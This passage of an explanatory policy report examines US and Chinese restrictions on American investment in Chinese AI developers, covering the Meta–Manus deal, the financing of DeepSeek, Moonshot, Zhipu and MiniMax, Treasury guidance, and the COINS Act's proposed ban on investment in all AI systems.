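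A stricter American rule might have prevented developments that favoured the United States. If the Treasury had stopped Benchmark's investment in the spring of 2025, Manus could have raised the same money from HSG or Tencent and stayed in Beijing, and Meta might never have had a company in Singapore to buy. At a hearing that May, senators asked Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, about the investment. He replied that America's greatest advantage in digital technology had been attracting the world's best people and giving them access to venture capital, but he did not defend investing in companies that stay abroad.

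The restrictions may also have helped draw founders out of China, if they believed that leaving would give them access to American money. This incentive depends on leaving actually changing their legal position. The ownership test already weakens it, because founders count as Chinese wherever they live. Officials could widen the test to catch companies that leave China only on paper, but that would give founders even less reason to actually leave.

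One company is not enough to tell which group is larger, and Manus may have moved mainly for other reasons. Yu describes the episode as a failed attempt to capture opportunities beyond China, which could mean customers as much as investors. But the case is a reason to doubt that every American investment in a Chinese-founded start-up helps China on balance.

### Beijing's controls on departing companies

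China banned the sale under its security review measures for foreign investment, in force since 2021. Zhou (2026), a lawyer in Beijing, writes in *The Meta-Manus deal* that this was probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign acquisition in the country's AI sector under those measures. Companies in Beijing now have to work out how far the decision extends.

The regulators treated the sale as a foreign investment in China, although, as Chambers points out, it formally took place outside China, between a Singapore company and an American one. They did not explain which connection to China gave them this power. It could have been the founders' citizenship, the Beijing company or the technology its staff had developed there. A founder who wants to leave therefore cannot tell which ties to cut first, and this uncertainty may deter more departures than a precise rule would.

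According to China Money Network, officials also objected to Manus's moving to Singapore without regulatory approval. When a Chinese technology company relocates to Singapore but keeps its working ties to China, some people call it "Singapore-washing". Wendy Chang of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research institute, took the case as a sign that Beijing would no longer tolerate companies that get around its rules in this way. Such moves also concern the American authorities, but because the companies keep ties to China.

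The order applies to the purchase of a company, and nothing in its published wording stops an engineer from resigning to join Meta. Still, China Money Network links it to a wider effort to keep American firms from acquiring Chinese AI talent as well as intellectual property. An acquisition gives the buyer a whole team that already knows how to work together, while hiring its members one at a time is slower and more likely to fail.

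Many Chinese start-ups use a "red chip" structure, in which an offshore holding company, often in the Cayman Islands, owns the Chinese business and sells shares to foreign investors. Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* reports that China's securities regulator has tightened its treatment of these structures and wants domestic companies to list in Hong Kong through H-shares instead, which are shares in companies incorporated in mainland China. The policy is not a response to Manus alone, but it makes the same kind of exit harder, because a company without an offshore parent has no foreign entity to sell or move.

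Rhodium Group likewise describes Beijing as building up its own outbound restrictions alongside the American ones. The two sets of rules can reinforce each other. Whether a Cayman company with Chinese founders counts as Chinese under the 2025 American rule depends on who owns it and where its managers work, and Benchmark's lawyers made use of that uncertainty. A company incorporated in mainland China counts as Chinese by registration alone.

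## How Chinese AI companies have raised money since 2025

China's best-known developers of large models stayed in China and raised far more than Manus, which went abroad to find investors. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax raised money mainly from Chinese technology groups, venture funds and state institutions, and the reports of DeepSeek's and Moonshot's 2026 rounds list no American investors. Zhipu and MiniMax have also sold shares to the public in Hong Kong, where the 2025 rule lets Americans buy them.

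### DeepSeek and its founder's money

High-Flyer, a hedge fund Liang Wenfeng built, financed DeepSeek from its founding in 2023. DeepSeek took no outside investment until June 2026, about a year and a half after it released V3. It then raised about 50 billion yuan ($7 billion), the largest first financing by any Chinese technology start-up, according to China Money Network's *DeepSeek Pauses Funding Round After Viral Comments on US-China AI Competition* (2026). The investors included Tencent, the battery maker CATL and a state fund for the AI industry. Liang himself invested the most, about 20 billion yuan, as Jiang and Chen (2026) reported in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*.

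Liang suspended DeepSeek's second round in July, reportedly annoyed that remarks attributed to him about competition with the United States had spread online. Some investors later hesitated over the price, according to China Money Network's *DeepSeek Considers Doubling Funding Round to $15 Billion* (2026), but demand was strong enough for DeepSeek to choose its investors. It favoured government and corporate funds and kept out funds that raise money from individuals. The target grew from 50 billion yuan to about 105.5 billion ($15.7 billion).

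DeepSeek did not announce its investors, but their names appeared in company registration records in November. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* reports that Tencent and CATL each supplied about 9.6 percent of the money, and the state-owned operator China Mobile and an entity of the broker Citic Securities supplied about 7.7 percent each. The round valued DeepSeek at 615.5 billion yuan ($91.7 billion). The round alone raised more than the $14.4 billion that Rhodium Group counted for all American venture investment in China in 2018, the peak year.

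These investors bought little influence. Together they hold 17.3 percent of DeepSeek, so Tencent's part of the round comes to about 1.7 percent, on top of whatever it bought in June. In the airline study by Bernstein and colleagues, companies benefited mainly from contact with their lead investors, and the lead investor in DeepSeek's first round was its own chief executive. According to the reports, DeepSeek raised money to get computing capacity and compete for staff. They do not mention advice.

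The 2025 rule could take little from DeepSeek, which had no American investor to lose.

### How DeepSeek learned without foreign investors

DeepSeek trained V3 and R1, the models that made it famous, before it sold any shares to outside investors. Some of its know-how came from High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that financed it. High-Flyer had assembled about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before the United States stopped their export to China in 2022, and its engineers had learned to run them as a single cluster. DeepSeek therefore received know-how along with an investor's money, as the White House believed would happen, but from a Chinese investor.

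DeepSeek took other methods from published research. Its January 2024 report on its first large language model described a design that largely followed Llama, which Meta had released with its weights and a technical paper. Weights are the parameter values a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model. For V3, DeepSeek adapted a technique from Meta researchers in which a model learns to predict several tokens at once instead of only the next one. If DeepSeek also distilled OpenAI's models, as OpenAI has alleged, it had another source of know-how that required no investor.

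Researchers know a great deal that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed and how to rescue an unstable training run. In a 2025 study for Stanford's Hoover Institution, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston traced the careers of about 200 researchers named on DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never left China to study or work, while about a quarter had spent time at an American institution. DeepSeek therefore benefited from some training at American universities and laboratories, but it relied mostly on researchers trained in China.

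Know-how also spreads between Chinese developers without a covered transaction, because DeepSeek publishes its methods and weights. Moonshot's report on Kimi K2 described an architecture similar to that of DeepSeek-V3, so Moonshot could start from a design that DeepSeek had already tested at scale.

DeepSeek shows that a developer can reach the frontier without foreign investors, but it is unusual because its founder also owns a hedge fund with thousands of advanced chips. A start-up without such a fund has to persuade investors before it can run any large experiment, so it is unclear from DeepSeek's history how many others could have done the same.

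### Moonshot's Chinese backers and American partners

Moonshot is a better test of the rule, because American money may have reached it through HSG, formerly Sequoia's Chinese arm. China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) lists HSG, Alibaba, Tencent and IDG Capital among Moonshot's backers. IDG Capital began in the 1990s as the Chinese venture business of an American publisher, so two of Moonshot's four best-known backers learned venture investing inside American firms.

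The company's value rose more than elevenfold in under a year.

| Date | Money raised | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | About $500 million | $4.3 billion |
| May 2026 | More than $2 billion, from Meituan, China Mobile, the private equity firm CPE and others | More than $20 billion |
| July 2026 | $3.5 billion | $35 billion |
| By October 2026 | A further private round | About $50 billion |

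The valuations for December and May come from TMTPost's *Kimi估值飙升至300亿美元，半年猛增6倍* (2026), and those for July come from ChinaTechNews.com's *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026), whose headline is in Singapore dollars. Moonshot originally sought $1 billion to $2 billion in that round. Investors offered more after it released Kimi K3, a model that came close to Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

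Moonshot plans to sell shares in Hong Kong. Kitson (2026), in *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO*, reports that the company is aiming for the first quarter of 2027 and may raise as much as $5 billion. Chinese agencies have reportedly opened data security investigations involving Moonshot and DeepSeek, which could change the date and the amount raised.

American banks are helping Moonshot without investing in it, which the rule allows. Goldman Sachs is one of the sponsors of its Hong Kong listing, and Bank of America has joined as a coordinator, according to *Moonshot's $5bn Hong Kong IPO and the gap in export controls* (Constantin, 2026). In Hong Kong, a sponsor investigates the company, helps it write the prospectus and advises it on meeting the exchange's rules, so Moonshot's managers can expect months of instruction from experienced bankers.

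Moonshot was also negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google in September about hosting Kimi K3 on their cloud services in return for a share of the revenue. Such a contract would make the model available to a very large number of business customers. Access to markets is one of the intangible benefits in Biden's order, and few venture investors could have provided as much as these three companies. An ordinary hosting contract falls outside the 2025 rule because nobody acquires equity.

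Constantin argues that Washington restricted China's access to chips but not to capital. That is true of export controls, but she overlooks the 2025 rule's limits on buying private shares. Her argument is stronger for companies that have already gone public.

### The Zhipu and MiniMax listings

Zhipu grew out of Tsinghua University in 2019, and its early backers included Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan and HSG. In 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that Prosperity7, a venture fund of the Saudi oil company Aramco, had joined a round of about $400 million. In January 2025 the Entity List decision closed Zhipu's private rounds to Americans. Within about two months, investors backed by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu had put in roughly 1.8 billion yuan ($250 million).

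MiniMax, founded shortly before ChatGPT was released, raised money from Alibaba, Tencent, HSG and the video-game company miHoYo. American pension funds and endowments may have held small stakes in both developers through HSG's dollar funds.

Zhipu and MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, raising about $560 million and $620 million respectively. Investors in MiniMax's offering included the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority and South Korea's Mirae Asset. By mid-June, Zhipu had a market value of $95 billion and MiniMax $17.7 billion, according to Jiang and Chen. Zhipu's market value had fallen to $66 billion by early September.

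Zhipu's stock market listing changed the rules for American funds investing in it, although its engineers, models and customers stayed the same. In December 2025, an American fund could not buy new shares in the company because of the Entity List. In January 2026, the fund could buy Zhipu's shares on the exchange without notifying the Treasury.

### The guidance of 23 December 2025

The Treasury clarified the exception for listed securities about two weeks before the two listings. McDermott Will & Schulte's *New guidance on OISP’s publicly traded securities exception and the COINS Act* (2026) goes through each of the new answers.

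The first concerns initial public offerings. Large investors often agree to buy shares before a company lists, and it was unclear whether this counted as investing in a private company. The department decided that the purchase is exempt if the shares are already trading publicly when the investor acquires them, regardless of when the investor agreed to buy them. The law firm McDermott Will & Schulte infers that Americans may act as cornerstone investors, who commit to a fixed amount in advance and are named in the prospectus. A fund's lawyer would still need to check when the fund becomes the owner, since a transfer before trading begins would not be exempt.

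The second covers later share sales. An American may buy new shares from a listed company if they are of the same class as the traded shares and interchangeable with them. The money from such a sale goes to the company, whereas a fund that buys existing shares on the exchange pays their previous owner. Zhipu could therefore raise money directly from Americans to train its next model, although an American who bought its private shares would have broken the law.

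Securities that convert only into listed shares are exempt when the investor buys them, but the investor has to assess the conversion separately.

The same guidance removed a limit on how much of a company some American investors could hold. Shareholders can nominate directors once they own 1 percent of a company incorporated in mainland China or 2.5 percent of one incorporated in Hong Kong, and having this right used to disqualify them from the exception. The exception now applies as long as all shareholders with similar holdings have the same right. The limit would have mattered mainly to very large funds, since 1 percent of Zhipu was worth about $660 million in September.

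### What a buyer of listed shares can pass on

| What the buyer might provide | Position under the listed-securities exception |
|---|---|
| New money, by subscribing to a share sale | Allowed, with ordinary shareholder rights |
| Its name, as a cornerstone investor | Allowed, on McDermott Will & Schulte's reading |
| A candidate for the board, whom shareholders may reject | Allowed if similar shareholders have the same right |
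| A director whom it appoints itself | Takes the purchase outside the exception |
| Vetoes over strategy or budgets | Takes the purchase outside the exception |
| Informal advice and introductions | Not restricted by the exception |

The exception therefore allows more than passive investment. A well-known American fund named in a prospectus gives the company standing, which Weinstein considered the most valuable thing American investors offered. The White House's assumption that stock-market investors provide no know-how holds for somebody who buys a few shares through a broker, but less obviously for a cornerstone investor whose staff have spent weeks questioning the managers.

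Board nominations leave a smaller gap. The exception depends on the rights attached to the shares, and these do not include a seat won in a vote of all shareholders. An American fund could apparently nominate one of its partners, who would advise the company as a director if elected. The founders and their Chinese backers often have enough votes to block this, and in those cases the partner would be elected only if they wanted the help.

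Even so, an investor in a listed company is usually much less involved with it than a venture capital investor would be. The investor can sell at any moment, which weakens its reason to spend time on the company. It usually owns a tiny fraction, and dozens of other shareholders would benefit from its advice without contributing. Companies also list late in their development. Zhipu had already trained several generations of models when it went public, and had little need for advice on basic matters such as hiring a finance director.

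### Notifications and enforcement

The Treasury Department received roughly 100 notifications in 21 months, or nearly five a month, from venture firms, asset managers, investment banks, individual investors and entrepreneurs. CSET's study found 401 deals with American investors over the seven years to 2021, which is coincidentally almost the same monthly rate.

The two counts measure different things. Notifications cover chip companies as well as AI developers, and two Americans who join the same round may each have to file. CSET counted every AI deal in its database, including those with companies too small or harmless for the 2025 rule to cover. The notifications show that some Americans kept investing in Chinese companies with listed activities after the rule took effect, but not whether there were more or fewer such investors than before, or whether any of them gave a company useful help.

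Yearly figures on American participation would be more informative, but the main counts, by CSET and CNAS, end in 2021 and 2023, so neither can show whether it changed in January 2025. The investors named in the 2026 rounds suggest that few of the leading developers' private backers are now American. For the many smaller companies, the number of notifications is the only official figure, and the Treasury has not said how many notifications concern AI.

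The department's summary of the programme's first 21 months describes no fine, prosecution or forced sale. The best-known inquiry, into Benchmark, has no clear outcome. Without a public penalty, investors have little evidence of how strictly officials will read the harder parts of the rule, such as what counts as developing an AI system.

### American investors' earlier retreat

American venture investment in China fell by about 91 percent between 2018 and 2022, according to Rhodium Group, so the 2025 rule cannot have caused most of the decline.

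China's own policies were one cause. In July 2021 its internet regulator ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing service Didi, days after Didi listed in New York. The same month the government barred companies that tutor schoolchildren in core subjects from making a profit, which wiped out much of the value of a large industry. Foreign investors learned that officials could do the same to their other Chinese holdings.

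These measures also made it harder for investors to cash out. Dollar investors in Chinese start-ups had often sold their shares through a New York listing, but few large listings followed Didi's. A fund that cannot return money to its limited partners has trouble raising the next one, so weak exits reduce new investment even if the start-ups are doing well.

Investors around the world later began to reassess China, and DeepSeek's success in 2025 sped up the change, according to Bloomberg's *China to curb US investment in tech companies after Meta deal*. American investors might therefore have returned to Chinese AI in 2025 and 2026 if nothing had stopped them. The rule may have mainly limited this return, an effect that would not show up in a comparison with the years just before.

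Beijing then added its own restrictions on American investment. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that the National Development and Reform Commission and other agencies had told several companies, including Moonshot and its Shanghai rival StepFun, to refuse capital from the United States unless the government approved it. Regulators also decided that ByteDance should not let existing shareholders sell their shares to Americans without permission. The aim was to keep American investors out of sensitive industries after Meta's purchase of Manus.

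From that point on, the absence of American investors from a private round is weak evidence of the 2025 rule's effect. Moonshot's rounds from May onwards came after Beijing's instruction, so if American investors stayed out, they may have been following the US rule, or Moonshot may have been following the instruction. The period from January 2025 to April 2026 is a fairer test of the rule, but it includes Benchmark's investment in Manus, which went ahead under the rule.

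The instruction suggests that Chinese officials thought these companies could still realistically raise American money. It also shows that the two governments disagree about which way know-how moves. Washington restricts such investments because Americans might teach Chinese companies something, while Beijing now restricts them because it fears losing technology to the Americans. Akcigit and colleagues' evidence on what investors learn suggests that know-how could move both ways in the same deal.

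Beijing's restrictions on offshore holding companies add to this barrier. China Money Network reported that Moonshot had to move its legal home to mainland China before filing for its listing, and StepFun was unwinding its overseas entities for the same reason. These changes will make private American investment harder even where both governments permit it.

### Whether other investors replace what Americans brought

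Critics of the restrictions argue that Chinese companies can raise money from other investors. As far as money is concerned, this is clearly true of the leading developers. DeepSeek raised about 155 billion yuan ($23 billion) over two rounds, and Moonshot raised more than it sought. Zhipu raised money from Saudi investors before the rule and from Chinese city governments afterwards. If American funds had been allowed into all of these rounds, they would probably have displaced other investors more than they increased the total.

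Supporters of the rule can accept all of this, since the White House was worried about know-how, not money. On this view, a Chinese state fund that replaces an American investor supplies the same cash but none of the contacts or experience, so the restriction has worked even if the company raises all the money it wants.

The strength of this reply depends on who replaces the American investors. City governments and sovereign wealth funds probably bring little technical help, although a Gulf fund can introduce a developer to customers in its region. Tencent and Alibaba, by contrast, train large models, run data centres and employ thousands of engineers, so they can tell a start-up more about training than an American venture firm could without hiring outside experts. HSG and IDG Capital offer much of the management advice and recruiting help that founders once sought from Silicon Valley.

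Technology groups can only partly replace independent investors because they have their own interests. Alibaba's models compete with Moonshot's, so Moonshot's founders may hesitate to discuss their research plans with Alibaba, and Alibaba may keep its best methods to itself. An American venture firm with no model of its own has less of a conflict, but it may have stakes in American AI companies that would not want it to share what it learned from them.

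American investors' contacts with American customers, engineers and laboratories are the hardest thing to replace, but Moonshot seems to have managed without them. Its founder, Yang Zhilin, trained in AI research at Carnegie Mellon University before starting the company, and three of the largest American technology companies were willing to discuss hosting its model, Kimi K3. The model's performance probably did more to bring about those discussions than any investor's introduction would have.

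That route is open only to a company that already has an excellent model. A founder with only a plan and a small team cannot get a meeting at Microsoft as easily, and an investor's reputation and contacts help most at that stage. If the 2025 rule has deprived Chinese AI companies of useful know-how, those companies are most likely young and little known. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax succeeded, and their financing does not show how many other companies might have done better with an American investor on the board.

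## The COINS Act and the proposed ban covering all AI systems

Young, little-known companies are also the slowest to reach the compute thresholds, since few have trained a large model when they look for their first investor. On 22 October 2026 the Treasury Department proposed dropping the thresholds and banning American investment in any covered foreign person that develops an AI system of any size. The proposed rule would carry out the COINS Act, which put Biden's programme into statute under President Trump.

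### How Biden's programme became law under Trump

Biden originally based the programme on a national emergency, which lapses unless the president renews it each year, and any successor could have revoked his order. Congress intended the Act largely to give the programme its own legal basis, according to Steptoe's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Outbound Investment Rules*.

Congressional leaders tried to pass outbound investment restrictions in December 2024, between Trump's election and his inauguration, by including them in a government funding bill. Elon Musk and Trump attacked the roughly 1,500-page bill, and Republican leaders withdrew it. Congress then passed a much shorter bill without the restrictions. Some Democrats suggested that Musk had wanted them removed because of Tesla's business in China, but his public objections were to the bill's length and spending. The restrictions were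 a small part of the bill, so its failure is weak evidence of opposition to them.

Trump ordered a review of Biden's order on his first day in office but did not revoke it. In his *America First Investment Policy*, a memorandum of 21 February 2025, he told officials to consider extending the restrictions to more industries, including biotechnology, hypersonics and advanced manufacturing. He also told them to consider covering publicly traded shares and money from pension funds and university endowments. The 2025 rule had exempted most such investments on the grounds that they carry little know-how.

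Congress then attached the COINS Act to the annual defence bill, which Trump signed on 18 December 2025. O'Melveny's *New Law Refines Scope of Outbound Investment Security Program* (2025) describes a broad bipartisan consensus behind the Act, and Rhodium Group credits the House Select Committee on the CCP with getting it started.

In the COINS Act, Congress kept the Treasury's approach of regulating transactions and not information. Covington (2025) found the Act's definition of a covered transaction essentially identical to the Treasury's. The Treasury had a reason for this approach under the emergency law, but Congress was free to write a different law and could have tried to cover paid advice to Chinese AI developers or the training of their engineers.

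### What the Act requires

The Act names five technologies. AI, semiconductors and quantum technology were already in the 2025 rule, and Congress added supercomputing and hypersonic systems, which travel at more than five times the speed of sound. The Treasury secretary may add others after consulting congressional committees and inviting public comment, according to the department's press release, republished as *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs* (2026).

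Besides China, the Act covers Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and it covered Venezuela for as long as Nicolás Maduro's government lasted (Orrick, *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments*, 2025). Maduro lost power in January 2026, and the proposed rule leaves Venezuela out. Sanctions already kept most American investment out of the other four, so adding them changes little for now, but it could matter if sanctions are eased. Trump had waived sanctions on Russia days before the Treasury published its proposal (Wiseman and Tang, *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*, 2026).

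The programme lasts seven years, according to the Congressional Research Service. Venture funds usually run for ten years, so a fund that an American firm raises in 2027 could outlast the ban unless Congress renews it.

Congress authorised up to $150 million to run the programme, but a separate spending law must provide the money. Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026) reports that the Treasury had asked for less than $10 million and authority to hire seven people.

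The Act requires the Treasury to set up a procedure for issuing advisory opinions on how the regulations apply. A fund in Benchmark's position could then ask the Treasury before investing instead of relying on its own lawyers, although Skadden expects the procedure to be narrow. The Act also allows the Treasury to publish a database of covered companies, an idea the department rejected in 2024.

The Treasury must issue final regulations within 450 days of the signing, by 13 March 2027. Until then the 2025 rule stays in force. The proposed rule would replace Part 850 of the Treasury's regulations with a new Part 851, and public comments on it are due by 7 December 2026.

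Congress directed the Treasury secretary to set the technical parameters that separate prohibited technology from notifiable technology. The proposed ban on all AI systems therefore comes from Scott Bessent's department, and a later secretary could bring back thresholds without new legislation. An investor challenging the ban in court might argue that Congress expected technical parameters and that a ban on every AI system has none.

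### A ban without thresholds

For AI, the proposed rule would replace both tiers with a single ban. According to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026), Americans could no longer make covered investments in covered foreign persons that develop any "super intelligence system", or SI system. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI, and it does not limit the ban to systems smarter than people.

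The definition of an AI system covers anything that runs on a model, according to Rhodium Group, which lists agent software, humanoid and industrial robots, self-driving vehicles and drones. The 2025 rule's definition is also broad, but its tests of use and compute narrow what the rule covers. Without those tests, the definition alone would determine which companies Americans may fund.

Suppose a company in Shenzhen sells invoicing software to small shops. It has trained its own model to read receipts, with 100 million parameters and 10 billion tokens of text. The usual formula gives:

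6 × (10^8) × (10^10) = 6 × 10^18 operations

That is about 1/17,000 of the notification threshold. An American fund can therefore currently buy a third of the company and take a board seat without telling anyone, but the proposed rule would make that purchase illegal.

The ban would also remove uncertainty about models near the old thresholds. Americans could not invest in the developers of any of the eight Chinese language models whose compute can be estimated from published figures, from Qwen2.5-72B to DeepSeek-V4-Pro. An investor would not need to know how DeepSeek counts the compute it uses for reinforcement learning, or whether it distilled an OpenAI model. A fund could no longer be barred from investing in a start-up that fine-tunes Llama while being allowed to invest in DeepSeek.

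The department argues that AI changes too quickly for any single benchmark. This is a good reason not to use a fixed numerical threshold, but it does not by itself justify a ban on every model. The department could have chosen a performance-based test or kept a threshold that exempted only the least capable systems.

Including agent software matters most for companies like Manus, which build products on other firms' models. Benchmark's lawyers could argue in 2025 that Manus did not develop the models it used. If an agent is an SI system, that argument fails, because Manus developed its agent. The rule would cover the know-how in that agent, which compute does not measure.

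The proposed ban would also reach many other companies. By late 2026 a programmer could build a simple agent on top of another company's model in an afternoon, so almost any Chinese software company might be developing one. A note in the 2025 rule excludes companies from the programme if they only use another firm's model. Whether the final rule keeps that protection for simple products could matter more than any other detail of the AI provisions.

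Applying both rules to the 401 deals that CSET counted between 2015 and 2021 gives a rough idea of the difference. Most of the deals were venture investments in Chinese AI companies, and the proposed ban would have stopped most of them. The 2025 rule would have affected far fewer. It would have covered mainly companies with listed uses, such as surveillance, because hardly any developer in the world used 10^23 operations before 2020.

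Biotechnology would become a prohibited sector, and the department would ban or require notice of investments in many more kinds of chips and chip-making equipment.

### Which companies would count as Chinese

The Treasury proposes to cover any company under the "control or direction" of a Chinese person, in addition to the companies that already count as Chinese by registration, management or ownership. According to Rhodium Group, a company would meet this test if a Chinese government body, company, citizen or permanent resident can direct its management through voting shares, by contract "or otherwise".

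A start-up in Singapore might have a founder who is a Chinese citizen and owns 20 percent of the shares, while investors from Singapore and Japan own the rest and control the board. All its managers and staff work in Singapore. Under the 2025 rule, the company would not count as Chinese. Under the new test, it probably would if the shareholders' agreement let the founder choose the senior managers, and Americans could not invest.

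The words "or otherwise" make the outer limit unclear. A chief executive directs a company's management by definition, so on a literal reading any foreign company with a Chinese citizen in charge could count, even one that had never done business in China. On a narrower reading, coverage would depend on who can dismiss the chief executive. Which reading applies matters for many start-ups in Singapore, London and Toronto, and investors will probably ask the department to settle it.

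The proposal would also widen the definition of "principal place of business". The term now means the place where managers direct the company's activities, and it would also cover the place where the company carries on its main business, regardless of its formal headquarters. A company with five executives in Singapore and 200 engineers in Beijing could no longer rely on its executives' location to keep its principal place of business outside China.

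That change fits the policy's purpose well, because know-how helps a company's engineers wherever the company has its headquarters. For example, an American director who helps a Singapore headquarters plan its next model is also helping the engineers in Beijing who will train it.

The control test fits less well. It would cover founders even after they had moved their company fully out of China, closing its offices there and taking the team along, as Manus's founders did before Meta bought the company, though advice to such a company may never reach anybody in China. Founders would therefore gain much less by leaving completely.

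Moving to the United States might still help a Chinese founder. If the final rule keeps the current exemption for Chinese citizens with American permanent residence, a founder who obtained that status could raise American money, while one who settled in Singapore could not. The US government would presumably prefer that these founders move to the United States, but few of them can get a visa as quickly as they need funding.

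### American executives abroad and the Pentagon's list

Under the current rule, an American partner at a foreign fund must stay out of deals that are prohibited for Americans. The proposed rule would also require the partner to notify the Treasury personally of any deal he or she knowingly directs that is notifiable but not prohibited, according to Rhodium Group. Rhodium expects this to complicate recusals.

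An American at a Singapore fund would have to work out whether a deal was notifiable and, if it was, give the US government details that the fund's other partners might consider confidential. Some funds will decide that it is simpler to keep Americans out of such decisions. This would hold back some know-how, since an American who helps choose an investment often goes on to help the company. It would also exclude Americans from decisions that the US government might want to know about.

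The notices would matter little for AI. If every AI developer is in the prohibited tier, no AI deals are left to report, and the American must recuse from every AI deal. The main restriction would be the existing ban on directing prohibited deals, which would expand from covering a few developers to covering much of China's technology industry.

A notifiable deal would also become prohibited if the target, or one of its affiliates or subsidiaries, is on the Pentagon's 1260H list of companies it considers Chinese military companies. In January 2025 the Pentagon added Tencent and CATL, both of which later invested in DeepSeek. An American could not then buy a stake in a chip designer that belonged to Tencent, even if the designer's own products would make the deal only notifiable. Investment in an AI developer would be prohibited whether or not the developer was on the list.

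The list would matter more if the Treasury dropped the flat ban and restored a notifiable tier for AI. Whether Americans may invest in a developer could then depend on its ties to a company on the list.

### The $50,000 floor

Wiseman and Tang report that the proposed rule would apply only to investments of more than $50,000. This change would loosen the programme, because the 2025 rule has no general minimum.

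Exempting investments below a floor makes sense if the danger is the money, because $50,000 pays for very little computing, but it makes less sense if the danger is the help investors give. The smallest investments in start-ups often come from angel investors, who invest their own money. Many of them are former founders or engineers, and they may know more about building an AI product than a large fund's partners do.

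Suppose an engineer who has trained large models in San Francisco invests $50,000 in a new Beijing company at a valuation of $2 million, for a 2.5 percent stake. If the company's valuation later reaches $1 billion, that stake would be worth $25 million, ignoring any shares issued in the meantime. The engineer would therefore have a strong reason to answer the founders' questions. This investment would be lawful unless the final rule attaches conditions to the floor, such as a ban on board seats. A fund that invested $1 million would be breaking the law even if it never spoke to the founders.

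The gap is probably small in practice. China's leading developers raise billions and do not need such small sums, and most American engineers do not know any founders in Beijing.

### The old and new rules compared

| | 2025 rule | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers closed to American investors | Those with military, intelligence or mass-surveillance systems, or models above 10^25 operations | Developers of any AI system |
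| AI deals that investors must report | Models above 10^23 operations, or uses such as cybersecurity and robot control | None, since the ban covers them all |
| Companies based outside China | Chinese if managed from China, or if Chinese persons hold half the shares, votes or board power | Also Chinese if a Chinese person can direct the management, or if the main business is in China |
| American executives at foreign funds | Must stay out of deals that the rule bans for Americans | Must stay out of every Chinese AI deal that the rule covers |
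| Investments of $50,000 or less | Covered | Exempt |
| Shares bought on an exchange | Allowed with ordinary shareholder rights | Still exempt |
| Advice, hiring, consulting and joint research without an investment | Not covered | Not covered |

The proposal would close most of the gaps created by measuring compute. A start-up could no longer avoid the restrictions by raising American money before its first large training run, or by training more efficiently to stay under the threshold. Refusing to publish compute figures, as Alibaba did for Qwen3-Max, would not help developers avoid them either.

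*Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions*, an alert by the law firm Wiley, notes that the new rule would not apply retroactively to stakes Americans already hold. An American who has lawfully joined the board of a notifiable developer could keep the seat and continue advising. Until the final rule takes effect, Americans can also still invest in such companies if the Chinese government allows it.

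The exception for listed shares also remains, although Trump's memorandum had raised the possibility of covering them. Moonshot hopes to list in Hong Kong in the first quarter of 2027, around the time the final rule is due. An American fund barred from buying Moonshot's private shares might then be able to buy its public shares a week later. Most other exceptions should remain too, since Skadden found that the Act largely keeps them, along with the penalties and the president's power to exempt deals in the national interest.

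Under the proposal, the Treasury would restrict investment in many more Chinese companies, but it would not control any new kind of help, and help given without an investment would still fall outside the programme. The proposal would therefore add much less protection against the transfer of technical know-how than its breadth suggests.

### The case for breadth

Bessent describes the aim as stopping adversaries "from using U.S. investment to develop critical technologies" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals*). According to the Treasury Department, Congress concluded that some American investments in dual-use technology help foreign adversaries modernise their armed forces, build surveillance states and abuse human rights.

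John Moolenaar, who chairs the House China committee, called the proposal a victory for the lawmakers who had worked together to keep American money out of sensitive Chinese industries. His statement, in the Select Committee on the CCP's *New Biotech Investment Rules Help Stop CCP Takeover of Medicine Supply Chains* (2026), discusses biotechnology but not AI. He also asked Congress to put the biotechnology rules into statute so that they would bind future administrations. The AI ban might not bind future administrations either, because it too depends on how a Treasury secretary uses the Act.

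Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Wiseman and Tang that "capital can accelerate military-relevant capabilities just as surely as technology transfer can." He treats capital as a danger separate from any technology that comes with it.

In 2023, the White House's argument was about know-how, not money. The Treasury Department still mentions the intangible benefits that accompany American investments when it recounts Biden's order, but Bessent, Moolenaar and Singleton all spoke mainly about money. The evidence for the argument about money is weaker, since DeepSeek and its leading rivals have raised ample money largely without Americans. That argument is also hard to reconcile with the proposal, which would still let Americans buy new shares from a listed developer such as Zhipu and so pay for its next model.

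Preventing the transfer of know-how is a better reason for a broad ban. An investor's help probably matters most in a company's first years, and a compute threshold misses most of that period. The flat ban covers a company as soon as it starts to develop anything that counts as AI.

Know-how also moves between companies. If an American investor teaches a maker of invoicing software how to recruit and manage machine-learning engineers, some of those engineers may later work for a military supplier. The Treasury reasoned similarly in 2024, when it refused to exempt companies that did only a little listed work. But this argument has no clear limit, because it would also justify a ban on investing in spin-offs from Chinese universities, or in any company that employs programmers.

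Simplicity is perhaps the most practical advantage of a ban covering all AI systems. An investor would need to know only that a Beijing start-up develops AI, and would not have to estimate its compute or judge what its chatbot was "designed" for. Officials could check a deal just as quickly. Under such a ban, Benchmark's legal argument about Manus would have been much shorter.

### Compliance and ordinary software companies

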